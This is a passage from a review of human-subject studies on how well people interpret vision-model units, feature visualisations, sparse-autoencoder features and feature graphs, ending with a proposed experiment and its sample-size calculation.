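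This concerns only the worst case, so it does not imply that feature visualisations are usually wrong. It also doesn't cover a viewer who has other evidence about the unit, such as its responses to photographs.

### Do dataset examples solve the problem?

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisations to form ideas about a unit but not to confirm those ideas, and always combining the visualisations with other evidence, including dataset examples. Dataset examples would expose both of their attacks, because the manipulated units still respond normally to photographs. A viewer who saw feathers in the dataset examples beside an optimised doughnut would know that something was wrong. However, the team warns that people can manipulate dataset examples too.

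Even if nobody has tampered with the dataset examples, a viewer who sees only the strongest ones learns little about the unit's weaker responses. The proof about extreme images points to the same problem. Showing examples from several levels of activation would help, especially when the photograph being explained activates the unit only moderately.

The residual replacement team chose dataset examples partly because earlier studies had found optimised images less helpful for vision transformers. Their graphs therefore avoid the problems specific to feature visualisation, but a label such as "round fruit" still depends on how someone interprets a few patches.

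A stronger check is to predict how a unit will respond to new images. The same team did this for features that seemed to detect curves. They drew curves at many angles and measured each feature's activation. Each curve detector in the second layer responded to a specific angle, and together they covered the full range. These results are much better evidence for the label "curve at this angle" than a row of similar patches would be.

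Such a test is easy for curves because a researcher can vary the angle and keep everything else the same. For "graffiti", the researcher could compare real or edited photos of the same freight car with and without graffiti, then try graffiti on walls and bridges. The test is harder for features with no clear description, such as one that responds to the space between two objects, because the researcher must first decide what would count as a correct prediction.

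## What do people learn from pictures of single features?

A line from "wheel" to "car" is only useful to viewers who can tell from the pictures that one unit detects wheels and the other detects cars. Someone who mistakes the wheel unit for a headlight detector will misread every line attached to it, even if the graph did well in ablation tests. To study what people learn from the picture of a single unit, some researchers ask them to rate how clear the picture seems. Others ask them to use the picture to predict what the unit will do, then check the predictions against the network.

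### Choosing the photograph that activates a unit

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) describe their experiment as the first test of how well people can predict the activations of hidden channels. For each GoogLeNet channel, participants saw nine reference images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it as little as possible. They then chose which of two new photographs also activated it strongly. The reference images were either feature visualisations, made with the method of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, or photographs from ImageNet. In a third condition, participants saw only the two new photographs.

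Ten people who knew about convolutional networks judged 45 channels in all three conditions. They chose correctly 92% of the time (±2) with photographs and 82% (±4) with feature visualisations. (The margins here and below are two standard errors.) With no reference images, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing. Photographs also made them more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster when they were right.

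The team had included the photographs as a simple baseline and did not expect them to perform best. Photographs often show several things together, which makes it hard to tell which one a feature responds to, but this may have helped participants in this test. If a dog and a tennis ball always appear together, a participant can pick the new photograph that shows both without knowing which one matters.

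A second experiment, with 23 people and 80 channels, compared ways of presenting the reference images. When shown only one strongly activating image, participants were right 73% of the time with photographs and 64% with feature visualisations. With nine strongly and nine weakly activating images, they were right 91% and 72% of the time. This matters for composites because a crowded graph has room for only one small picture per node. Summit, for example, shows a single feature visualisation for each channel until the viewer hovers over it, and participants did worst with that arrangement.

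The 13 participants without expertise did about as well as the 10 experts, so ordinary viewers are probably not at a disadvantage in reading a node. Channels that researchers picked for their clear pictures were only slightly easier than random ones, and the difference wasn't significant. But that comparison included only nine hand-picked channels and ten people, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

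Borowski and colleagues made the task as easy as they could, to find an upper limit on how much the pictures help. Out of 50,000 photographs, the weakly activating one always came from the 20 that activated the channel least, and the strongly activating one came from near the top. But a photograph that someone wants explained will often activate a unit moderately, and Geirhos and colleagues proved that knowing the two extremes guarantees little about the responses in between.

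### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

The same group then designed a test that participants should not be able to solve by resemblance alone. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) took a photograph that strongly activated a GoogLeNet channel and made two copies, each with a plain square covering a different part. They placed one square where it reduced the activation most and the other where it reduced it least. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the channel more.

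Suppose the photograph shows a dog, with one square over its eyes and the other over its ears. A participant who knows only that the channel responds to dogs has to guess, while one who knows that it responds to eyes can answer. Feature visualisations should help participants answer correctly if they isolate the cause of an activation.

The experiment had five conditions with 50 online participants each. People were right 68% of the time (±4) with feature visualisations, although the paper's results section gives 67%. They were right 60% of the time (±3) with no reference images, and 66% or 67% of the time with photographs, a mixture of photographs and feature visualisations, or photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch. Every kind of picture therefore helped a little, and feature visualisations had no substantial advantage over the others.

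Carelessness is unlikely to explain the low scores. The team excluded people who failed its attention checks, and the two authors who designed the task scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the online participants. Simple rules did almost as well as people with pictures. Always choosing the copy whose square covers the plainer area scores 63%, and so does always choosing the copy whose square hides less of the main object.

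Accuracy varied widely between channels. One late channel, which seemed to respond to yellow and black, was easy to predict, but participants did clearly worse than chance on one early channel. They also tended to do better when the two squares differed more in their effect on the activation. Some errors may come from the squares' fixed size of 90 by 90 pixels. A square that covers a small dog's eyes may also cover its nose, and then even a perfect understanding of the channel is of limited use.

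Together, the two experiments suggest that people can learn from pictures what kind of photograph a channel responds to, but much less about which part of the photograph causes the response. Viewers need to know the part to understand a feature graph, because an edge from "eye" to "dog's head" means little to someone who can't tell the two detectors apart.

### What people can guess without a picture

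MACO, a newer kind of feature visualisation, did better in a similar test. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method, which treats an image as a sum of waves, from coarse to fine. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests lie. MACO fixes the magnitudes at their averages over natural images and lets the optimiser change only the phases. This stops the optimiser from filling the image with the fine noise that spoils older feature visualisations of deep networks.

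Before the main study, the team ran a pilot with 42 people, placing the squares as Zimmermann and colleagues had. Participants who saw no feature visualisations were right 83% of the time. The less harmful square often lay on the background, so people only had to choose the copy in which the object was still visible.

Without a control group, this 83% would look like a success. It is slightly higher than the 82% that people achieved with feature visualisations in Borowski and colleagues' experiment, where guessing gave about 50%. A control group is indispensable because it measures how much people can work out from the test photographs alone, and that depends on how the researchers choose and edit them. One way to take it into account is to calculate what share of the errors the pictures remove:

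share of errors removed = (accuracy with pictures − accuracy without) ÷ (100% − accuracy without)

| Test | Accuracy without pictures | Errors removed by feature visualisations | Errors removed by photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a photograph | about 50% | 64% | 84% |
| Choosing between two covered copies | 60% | 20% | 15–18% |

The control group in the pilot got 83% of trials right, which left little room for improvement. For the main study, Fel and colleagues therefore moved the less harmful square to another object in the photograph, or to a different part of the same object. They recruited 191 people and analysed the answers of 174. Each person was assigned to one of four conditions: no visualisations, the older feature visualisations, MACO's visualisations, or MACO's with a mask that fades out unimportant areas. Each participant judged 57 pairs, covering 19 classes in three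 networks.

Both versions of MACO helped people significantly more than the older feature visualisations, which did not differ significantly from no pictures. The team reports that the log-odds of a correct answer were 0.69 higher than the control group's with the mask and 0.92 higher without it. For someone who would be right 60% of the time without pictures, those gains would mean being right about 75% and 79% of the time. The vision transformer was harder to predict than the two convolutional networks.

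These results provide little evidence about the hidden nodes of a composite, because all the units came from the output layer. For the "peacock" logit, people only need to learn from the visualisation that they should look for a peacock. They would learn the same thing from the word "peacock", but no condition tested that. A control group that saw the class names would show whether MACO's pictures add anything to a label.

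The team excluded 17 people who had scored significantly below chance. They may have misunderstood the instructions, but a visualisation that consistently misled its viewers would produce the same low scores, so the exclusion is also a reason for some caution.

### Do larger models have clearer units?

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), a study that Zimmermann also led, tested whether better networks have units that are easier to understand, using the two-photograph task on 80 units from each of nine models. Units were no easier to predict in larger models or in models trained on more data, and neither the architecture nor the training method made them easier to predict. The study looked only at individual units, so a network could still have clear features spread over many of them.

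The scores may also not be comparable between models. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated the task for two of the nine models, but replaced the strongly activating reference photographs with photographs from the middle of each unit's ranking. These contain almost no information about what the unit detects, so people should have been right half the time. They were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the vision transformer ViT-B/32. The weakly activating reference photographs probably gave them a clue. If all of these show corn, and so does one of the two test photographs, the other test photograph is more likely to be the correct answer.

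The original scores were 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. Colin and colleagues subtract the new baselines and conclude that the order reverses, because the transformer then has the larger gain. But this depends on the calculation, since the two models are practically equal in the share of errors removed, at 57.5% and 56.9%. It is safer to conclude that the experiment doesn't show which model has clearer units.

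Colin and colleagues then replaced the two-photograph choice with tasks that people can't solve by elimination, and used features from sparse autoencoders instead of neurons. Participants saw a MACO visualisation of a feature, nine photographs that activated it strongly, and a heatmap for each photograph. Some then clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new photograph. Others described the feature in words and rated their confidence.

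The score for a click depends on how the clicked pixel ranks in a heatmap of the feature's response. A pixel with the average response scores 50, and the strongest pixel scores 100. If 80% of the pixels lie below the average, a pixel that ranks above 90% of the others is halfway in rank between the average and the top, so a click on it scores 75.

After quality checks, the team analysed about 13,400 answers from 377 people. Here "agreement" is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature, as a language model measured it:

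| Vision transformer | Trained with | Click score | Agreement | Confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | class labels | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | class labels | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | images and text | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | images only | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | images and text | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | images only | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

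The four general-purpose models, which did not learn from class labels, had less interpretable features than the classifier of the same size. The models' performance on other tasks did not explain the differences, but with only six models, the study could have detected only a very strong relationship. People did better with models whose features respond in small, compact areas, and with models that group images into broad categories much as people do.

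The click scores are good evidence that people could locate many of these features, but people would probably score above 50 even without the pictures. The team chose features that were important for the model's prediction on a photograph, so many of them probably lie on the main object, where people would tend to click anyway. As with the covered copies, measuring how much the pictures added would require a group that saw no explanation.

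### Rating sparse-autoencoder features

Most evidence that sparse autoencoders give clearer nodes than neurons comes from ratings. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, the team judged whether each of 640 randomly mixed pictures per layer was interpretable, without knowing whether it showed a feature or a neuron. "Yes" counted as 1, "maybe" as 0.5 and "no" as 0, and each rating came with a short explanation. Because the team's knowledge of the field might have biased their ratings, 16 non-experts also took part.

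Both groups rated the features higher than the neurons in every layer. Features in the middle layers were harder to interpret than early or late ones. Many represented abstract properties, such as vanishing points, which took a lot of effort to recognise. The middle of a feature graph may therefore be the hardest part to follow, although that is where simple patterns turn into parts of objects.

The features' advantage over neurons is fairly convincing, because the raters saw both in the same format and didn't know which was which. The comparison between layers is less certain, because the pictures included the classes of the photographs that activated the unit most. These labels gave raters the name of a late feature for one kind of apple, but not of a feature for a vanishing point.

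Parchami-Araghi and colleagues asked 38 volunteers to rate the interpretability of FaCT's concepts, and of channels from B-cos networks without autoencoders, on a five-point scale. The sample contained 100 early and 100 late concepts, and 30 early and 30 late channels. For each one, the volunteers saw the ten photographs that activated it most, with the pixels responsible highlighted. They rated FaCT's concepts as much more interpretable than the channels, both early and late.

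The team also tested whether the highlighting helped by showing each concept to one group with it and to another without it. Each group saw some concepts with highlighting and others without, so a generous group would raise the ratings of both forms. Highlighting raised the ratings of early concepts by about 0.5 points on average, but by 2.5 points for a concept that responded to upward curves and by 3 for one that responded to backgrounds. The rise for curves makes sense, since ten whole photographs with a curve somewhere in each have little else in common.

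The largest gains are probably exaggerated. The 38 raters were split into ten groups of about four, so one or two people could change a concept's average considerably, and the team picked these examples because their scores had risen most. The comparison chart has a similar problem because it covers only concepts that scored 2.5 or less without highlighting. Some of those will have scored low by chance and would tend to score higher with a new group, with or without highlighting.

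### Why a high rating is not enough

A rating records whether people believe they have found a feature's meaning, but not whether they are right. If the top photographs for a feature all show school buses, many people will label it "school bus" and rate it as clear, even if it responds to any large yellow object. A prediction task can expose the mistake by including a yellow digger among the test photographs.

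In the experiments above, people's ratings did not always match how well they made predictions. DINOv2 had the highest average confidence rating in Colin and colleagues' study, but the lowest click score and the lowest agreement between descriptions. Borowski and colleagues found the opposite. Their participants rated the feature visualisations of three channels, on average, as neither intuitive nor unintuitive, yet participants using feature visualisations chose correctly 82% of the time in the main task. The researchers were often surprised that people had found the right answer, and could not explain how they did it.

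The ratings support using sparse-autoencoder features as nodes, but they don't show that viewers understand those nodes correctly. The study with click scores comes closer, but it covered only the last layer of each model, and raters found the middle layers hardest. A better test would give people features and neurons from every layer, ask them to predict responses to new photographs that activate them to varying degrees, and include a group that sees no pictures.

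Because such tests are expensive, some researchers have tried to replace the human participants with models. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus et al., 2026) adapts a method from work on language models. A captioning model describes every patch of the photographs. A language model then reads the captions and activations for five photographs that strongly activate a feature, and proposes what the feature responds to. Next, a language model uses only that explanation and the captions to predict the activation of each patch in ten other photographs, five strongly activating and five random. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

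The team checked this score in a study with people, then compared it with the usual automatic measures, such as how sparse the features are and how well they reconstruct the original activations. Those measures correlated neither with the new score nor with each other, so a feature that does well on one of them may still be hard for people to understand. The new score can also underrate some features, because the language model never sees the images. If the captions use "a curved edge" for every angle, a feature that detects curves at one angle will score badly, even though a person looking at the patches might recognise it at once.

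## Are composites easier for people to interpret?

The experiments with single units don't show what happens when a viewer sees dozens of linked pictures at once. The neighbouring pictures could help the viewer interpret each unit correctly, or they could just be more pictures to misread.

### Why links might help, and why they might not

Composites may be easier to interpret partly because context can settle an ambiguous picture. On its own, GoogLeNet's channel 55 could stand for cat faces, car fronts or cat legs. If a graph shows windows and wheels feeding the channel, and the channel feeding "sports car", the car front is the obvious reading. Links also add information. A viewer can't tell from separate pictures of a window, a wheel and a patch of fur that the first two excite a car detector and the third inhibits it.

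The risk of misreading a composite grows with the size of the graph. If a viewer identifies any one unit correctly 80% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, the viewer gets all four units on a path right only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). Context could raise that figure, or lower it if one mistake leads to the next.

The lines can also be wrong. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) gives the example of an attention head with a saturated softmax, which puts nearly all its attention in one place. Gradient-based attribution then tends to underestimate how much ablating the earlier node would change the later one. Vision transformers use the same kind of attention, so a thin line in one of their graphs could represent a strong influence.

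A graph can also make a weak explanation persuasive. *Bluff* (Das, Park and colleagues, 2020) draws graphs of GoogLeNet to study adversarial attacks, which are slight changes to an image that make a network mislabel it. It colours channels by whether they matter for the original class, for the class the attacker wants, or only for attacked images. In one example, an attack made the network label diamondback snakes as "vine snake", and the graph showed strongly activated channels for the colour blue. This surprised the researchers, because vine snakes are green. They suggested that the attack activated the blue channels as an indirect way to activate the channels for green leaves and green bumps.

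That explanation fits the graph, but so does a less interesting one, in which the attack activated the blue channels as a side effect and they hardly changed the label. Ablating those channels would help to decide between the two, but the example does not include that test. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) warns that interpreting visualisations risks overgeneralising, and recommends further experiments before relying on the result.

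### Who has interpreted the published graphs?

Most interpretations of composites come from the people who made them. Olah and colleagues interpreted the car circuit in *Zoom In*, Hohman and colleagues the tench graph, Kowal and colleagues the tow truck, and Kwon and colleagues the scoreboard. Achtibat and colleagues named the channels in the bee-eater graph themselves. Das and colleagues' examples are usage scenarios that the team worked through, not a study with users. These researchers knew their methods well and could choose which graphs to publish, so their readings don't show how a newcomer would interpret a typical graph.

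Yang and colleagues had human experts manually group features with similar functions in their graphs of a vision–language model. To test the groups, they suppressed the features for Mars and activated those for Earth, and the later features and the answer changed to Earth. This is good evidence that the groups affected the model's output, but it doesn't show that another person would have formed the same groups or drawn the same conclusion from the finished graph. The work is also slow. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes labelling features as labour-intensive and proposes to automate it.

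*NeuralVis* (2019), an early tool tried by outside users, lets engineers compare a network's intermediate outputs for an original image and an attacked one. Ten participants used it on two small networks and finished their tasks in time. They said they could tell which feature influenced the output, but this was only their impression, and no comparison group did the tasks without the tool.

A direct test would compare how easily people interpret a multi-layer feature graph and the same units shown without links. Four searches found no such test, but one may exist, because the searches covered only arXiv and relied mainly on excerpts of papers. The closest experiments test other kinds of linked explanation, or composites whose units are not linked.

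### Graphs of image regions

Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, tested a graph whose nodes are parts of a photograph instead of units inside the network. They divide the photograph into 49 patches and search for regions that preserve at least 90% of the classifier's original confidence when everything else is hidden, and that contain no smaller region that does the same. Up to three of these regions become the starting nodes of a "structured attention graph".

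Each line then leads to a copy of the region with one more patch removed, and each node shows the classifier's confidence. For example, a goldfinch's head and wing might give 95%, the head alone 80% and the wing alone 45%, so the viewer can see that the head matters more than the wing. The graph stops growing at nodes below 40%.

The team recruited 60 engineering students and assigned each one type of explanation, either a structured attention graph, a Grad-CAM heatmap or an I-GOS heatmap. For each of ten photographs, participants saw two copies with different parts covered and chose the one they thought the classifier would more confidently give the original label. They answered first without the explanation and then with it. Guessing would give 5 correct answers out of 10 on average.

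| Explanation | Mean correct answers out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Structured attention graph | 8.6 |
| I-GOS heatmap | 5.4 |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 5.3 |

The difference is very large for an experiment of this kind. Participants with graphs were also more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, whereas those with heatmaps were about equally confident either way. Participants took longer to read the graphs.

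However, the test suits this kind of graph unusually well. The graph shows the classifier's confidence for many partly hidden versions of the photograph, and the questions concern two more versions of it. Participants could also click on an answer to highlight the nodes that shared patches with it. Someone could therefore do well by looking up the most similar case, without forming a general idea of how the classifier works. A feature graph has no such list of cases, so a viewer would have to infer the answer from the units and their links.

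Shitole and colleagues then tested two reduced versions on 40 more students. One group saw the graph but couldn't click on it, and the other could click but saw only the starting regions. Both groups scored significantly lower than the group with the full version, though the group that saw the graph without clicking still scored higher than both heatmap groups.

The result for the starting regions comes close to showing that links help, but removing the graph took away both the lines and all the smaller regions with their confidence values. The missing values alone could explain the lower scores. A version with every region and value, in random order and without lines, would have separated the two effects.

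### Finding a planted shortcut

Achtibat and colleagues tested a display that does use internal units. They fine-tuned two VGG-16 networks, one of which learned to rely on a thick black border around the image. Participants looked at explanations for images with the border and judged whether it had influenced the prediction. They were recruited online, mostly had no background in AI, and were split into five groups of 25 that each saw one type of explanation. The composite group saw example images for individual channels and heatmaps made with CRP, the team's method for separating the channels' contributions. The other groups saw ordinary heatmaps.

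| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it did not | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRP with example images | 89% | 73% | 81% |
| Grad-CAM | 75% | 53% | 64% |
| Integrated gradients | 54% | 50% | 52% |

People who used CRP gave significantly more accurate answers than people who used any of the four heatmap methods, including two that the table leaves out. But more than a quarter of the CRP group's answers said the border had an influence when it had none. In every group, people were better at noticing an influence than at recognising that there was none, so a study that planted a shortcut in every classifier would overstate how well a display works.

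Participants' opinions of the displays were a poor guide to how accurately they answered. They rated CRP the least clear, and the team suspects that the amount of information overwhelmed some people. The group with integrated gradients was the most confident, at about 77%, although its answers were hardly better than guesses. This composite was therefore harder to interpret than a heatmap in the sense that people found it less clear, but easier in the sense that they reached the right conclusion more often.

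The study provides little evidence about links between channels, because the paper mentions heatmaps and example images in this display but no lines between channels. It also provides little evidence about whether the display helps people discover artefacts, because the question named the artefact. Someone who knows that the border may be a problem can look for it in each heatmap, but a developer with a new classifier usually doesn't know what to look for. Achtibat and colleagues propose testing how such prior knowledge affects the results.

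A second experiment suggests that a list of concepts can be enough for such a task. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) describes a study with 50 people and two classifiers. The photographs had captions such as "cab", and one classifier relied on the caption while the other relied on the object. With heatmaps, only 52% of the participants could tell which classifier was which, but with concept scores they almost always could.

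These scores come from TCAV, an earlier method related to Visual-TCAV. A TCAV score is the share of a class's images for which a small step towards the concept would raise the class score. Because a person chooses and names the concepts in advance, someone who sees a high score for "caption" hardly has to work out that the classifier relies on captions. In both studies, people found the shortcut without needing lines between units. A graph would be more useful when it matters how a feature affects the label, for instance if a caption did so only by activating a unit for "taxi sign".

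### Exploring concepts and judging their links

*ConceptExplainer* (Huang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) presents a system that draws lines between classes rather than between layers. It finds groups of similar image patches for each GoogLeNet class, gives each group a TCAV score, and joins similar groups from different classes. Stripes, for example, connect "zebra" with "lionfish".

Ten people with no expertise in deep learning, nine of them graduate students in computer science, used the system for an average of 86 minutes. They explained which concepts made sense for a class, compared two classes that the network often confuses, and looked for what seven kinds of vehicle have in common. They then explored freely and gave the system mostly positive ratings. Participants said the links made shared concepts easy to find.

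Some comments support the argument from context. Several participants looked at similar concepts to check their interpretation of one that interested them. Two people noticed without prompting that photographs of real tigers in the data were labelled "tiger cat".

Other comments described difficulties with the composites. Some participants got stuck on groups of patches with no common theme. Four had trouble matching a concept to the place where it appeared in the photograph. Three could not explain some results, such as lettering that spelled "police" counting against "police van". The display did not explain these results, or show whether snow and white fur together support "white wolf" more than either does alone. Huang and colleagues name showing such combined effects as a logical next step.

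The study had no comparison group and reports no score for correct answers, so it can't show whether the lines improved understanding. The team also interviewed three deep-learning experts, who suggested adding the network's inner structure to the display. Huang and colleagues thought this would probably not suit non-experts, and they describe NeuroCartography, a system that groups neurons responding to the same images, as a tool for experts too. Their expectation about non-experts is reasonable but untested. In the earlier experiment with single GoogLeNet channels, people without expertise did about as well as experts.

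In other studies, people judge links between concepts one at a time. *CFM* (2026) asked online raters to score the relationship between two concepts on a five-point scale, using 990 pairs connected in its hierarchy and 110 random pairs as a control. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) asked participants whether a sub-concept is an example of its parent concept, and used randomly chosen sub-concepts as a control.

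Random pairs are a useful check against raters who approve of everything. But the raters judge whether a relationship makes sense to them, not whether the network uses it. They would give a wheel and a car a high score even if the network's car detector ignored wheels.

Fel and colleagues recruited 73 people for two tasks to test CRAFT, which splits concepts from late layers into sub-concepts from earlier layers. In the first task, participants looked for the odd one out among image crops that otherwise belonged together, 15 times with concepts and 15 times with sub-concepts. In the second, they chose between a concept and a sub-concept 15 times. These tasks test whether the split produces more coherent groups, but participants did not have to work out how the sub-concepts form the concept.

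### How many concepts will people accept?

*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) varied the number of concepts in an explanation. Each explanation listed named concepts with weights, such as +4.2 for "bed" and −1.3 for "sofa" in the score for "bedroom". For each of ten photographs, participants ticked the concepts they could see, and the interface added up the weights for four possible classes. A further group saw ten example images for each class instead of concepts. In total, 125 people took part.

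| Explanation | Concepts in the photograph that people recognised | Median time per photograph | Correct predictions of the classifier's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example images | n/a | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

(For the groups with concepts, the last column uses the class with the highest total after participants had ticked the concepts.)

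People took longer and overlooked more when they were shown more concepts, but the predictions hardly changed. Recognition may have dropped partly because people spent less time on each concept, about 1.4 seconds in a list of 32 compared with 2.2 seconds in a list of 8. The small advantage of concepts over example images could easily be chance, because scores varied widely within each group.

The participants also saw how much accuracy an explanation gains from additional concepts, then chose whether they preferred explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts. Of the participants, 28% chose 8, 33% chose 16, 21% chose 32 and 6% chose 64, which leaves about 12% for 4. From these choices, Ramaswamy and colleagues derive an upper limit of 32 concepts.

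The 32-concept limit is tentative because it rests on participants' preferences, and nobody did the prediction task with more than 32 concepts. About 73% of participants preferred 16 or fewer, so a designer could just as well conclude that 32 is too many for most people. All the participants were online workers with limited knowledge of machine learning, and the team expects that developers debugging a model might accept more complexity.

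Feature graphs quickly exceed the limit. A graph with three features in each of 12 layers has 36 nodes. In each layer, Das and colleagues select ten channels for each of the two classes and five for each attack strength, so a graph of nine layers at a single strength can have up to 225 channels. In *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces features through an image generator instead of a classifier, graphs for image features still had a median of 310 nodes after pruning.

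These numbers are not directly comparable with a list of words. A viewer of a graph can follow one path and ignore the rest. But each node takes more work than a word because the viewer has to infer its meaning from pictures, and the viewer also has to read the lines between nodes. A cautious designer would start with 16 nodes or fewer and let the viewer open more.

### An experiment that isolates the links

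To find out whether links help, an experiment has to change the lines and keep everything else the same. Participants could be assigned at random to four groups:

1. No picture: they see only the photograph, the classifier's label and the question.
2. Unlinked units: they also see the pictures of the units, arranged by layer.
3. Correct links: they see the same pictures in the same places, joined by lines.
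4. Shuffled links: they see as many lines, with the same thicknesses and between the same layers, but the lines connect the wrong units.

The group without pictures serves as a control, as in the earlier tests with covered photographs. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) suggests repeating those tests with learned directions instead of neurons. The comparisons between the groups each answer a different question:

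| Comparison | What a difference would show |
|---|---|
| Unlinked units and no picture | What the pictures contribute |
| Correct links and unlinked units | What people gain from adding the lines |
| Correct links and shuffled links | Whether it matters that the lines are correct |
| Shuffled links and unlinked units | Whether false lines mislead people |

The shuffled group is the most important addition. If people do equally well with correct and shuffled links, they are probably ignoring the lines, even if both groups like them. If they do worse with shuffled links than with none, they are following the lines, so an inaccurate graph can do harm.

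The researchers should confirm the correct links by ablation. If they took the links straight from an attribution method, a poor result could mean either that people can't use links or that the links were wrong. They should also leave out shuffled links that happen to match a real influence.

In one task, participants would predict the effect of an ablation. For example, they might be asked whether switching off the wheel unit or the grass unit lowers the logit for "school bus" more. The researchers would then run both ablations to find the answer. The question could ask about an effect two layers later, or in a new photograph of the same class. It should not ask about the strength of a line on the screen, because participants could read off the answer, as they may have done with the structured attention graphs. The researchers should use a pilot study to remove questions that most people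 answer correctly without pictures.

In the other task, participants would look for a planted shortcut. Half of the classifiers would rely on an artefact, such as a caption, and the other half would be trained on images containing the same artefact without learning to use it. Participants would describe anything suspicious before they saw a list of possible shortcuts, so that the task tested whether they could discover a shortcut without being prompted. The researchers would score both missed shortcuts and false alarms. Some shortcuts should work through an intermediate unit, since a list of the important units would already reveal a direct shortcut.

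Both tasks should record accuracy, time and confidence. Confidence matters most in the shuffled group. If those participants are less accurate than the group with correct links but equally confident, the graph has misled them.

### How many answers the experiment needs

In the earlier experiment with covered photographs, people were right 60% of the time without pictures and 68% with feature visualisations. An experiment that aims to detect a difference of this size needs more answers than most of these studies collected. The usual formula for comparing two proportions gives the number per group:

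n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The value 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, so that a difference would appear by chance in one of 20 experiments if there were none. The value 0.84 corresponds to a power of 80%, which is the chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For 60% and 68%:

n = 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.2176) ÷ 0.0064 ≈ 560

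Each group therefore needs about 560 independent answers. Answers from the same person are not independent, because some people are better at the task than others. If each person gives m answers and the correlation between them is r, the number has to grow by this factor:

1 + (m − 1) × r

With 20 answers per person and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95. Each group then needs about 1,090 answers from 55 people, or 220 people for all four groups. The correlation of 0.05 is an assumption, and a pilot study should measure the actual value. If it is 0.1, each group would need about 82 people.

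Links may also add less than pictures do. If people already answer 68% of questions correctly with unlinked units, and correct links raise this to 72%, the same formula requires about 2,060 independent answers per group. An experiment with 560 per group would probably miss the improvement, and might lead researchers to conclude wrongly that links make no difference. The answers should also cover many graphs from several classifiers, because even a thousand answers about five graphs are weak evidence about other graphs.
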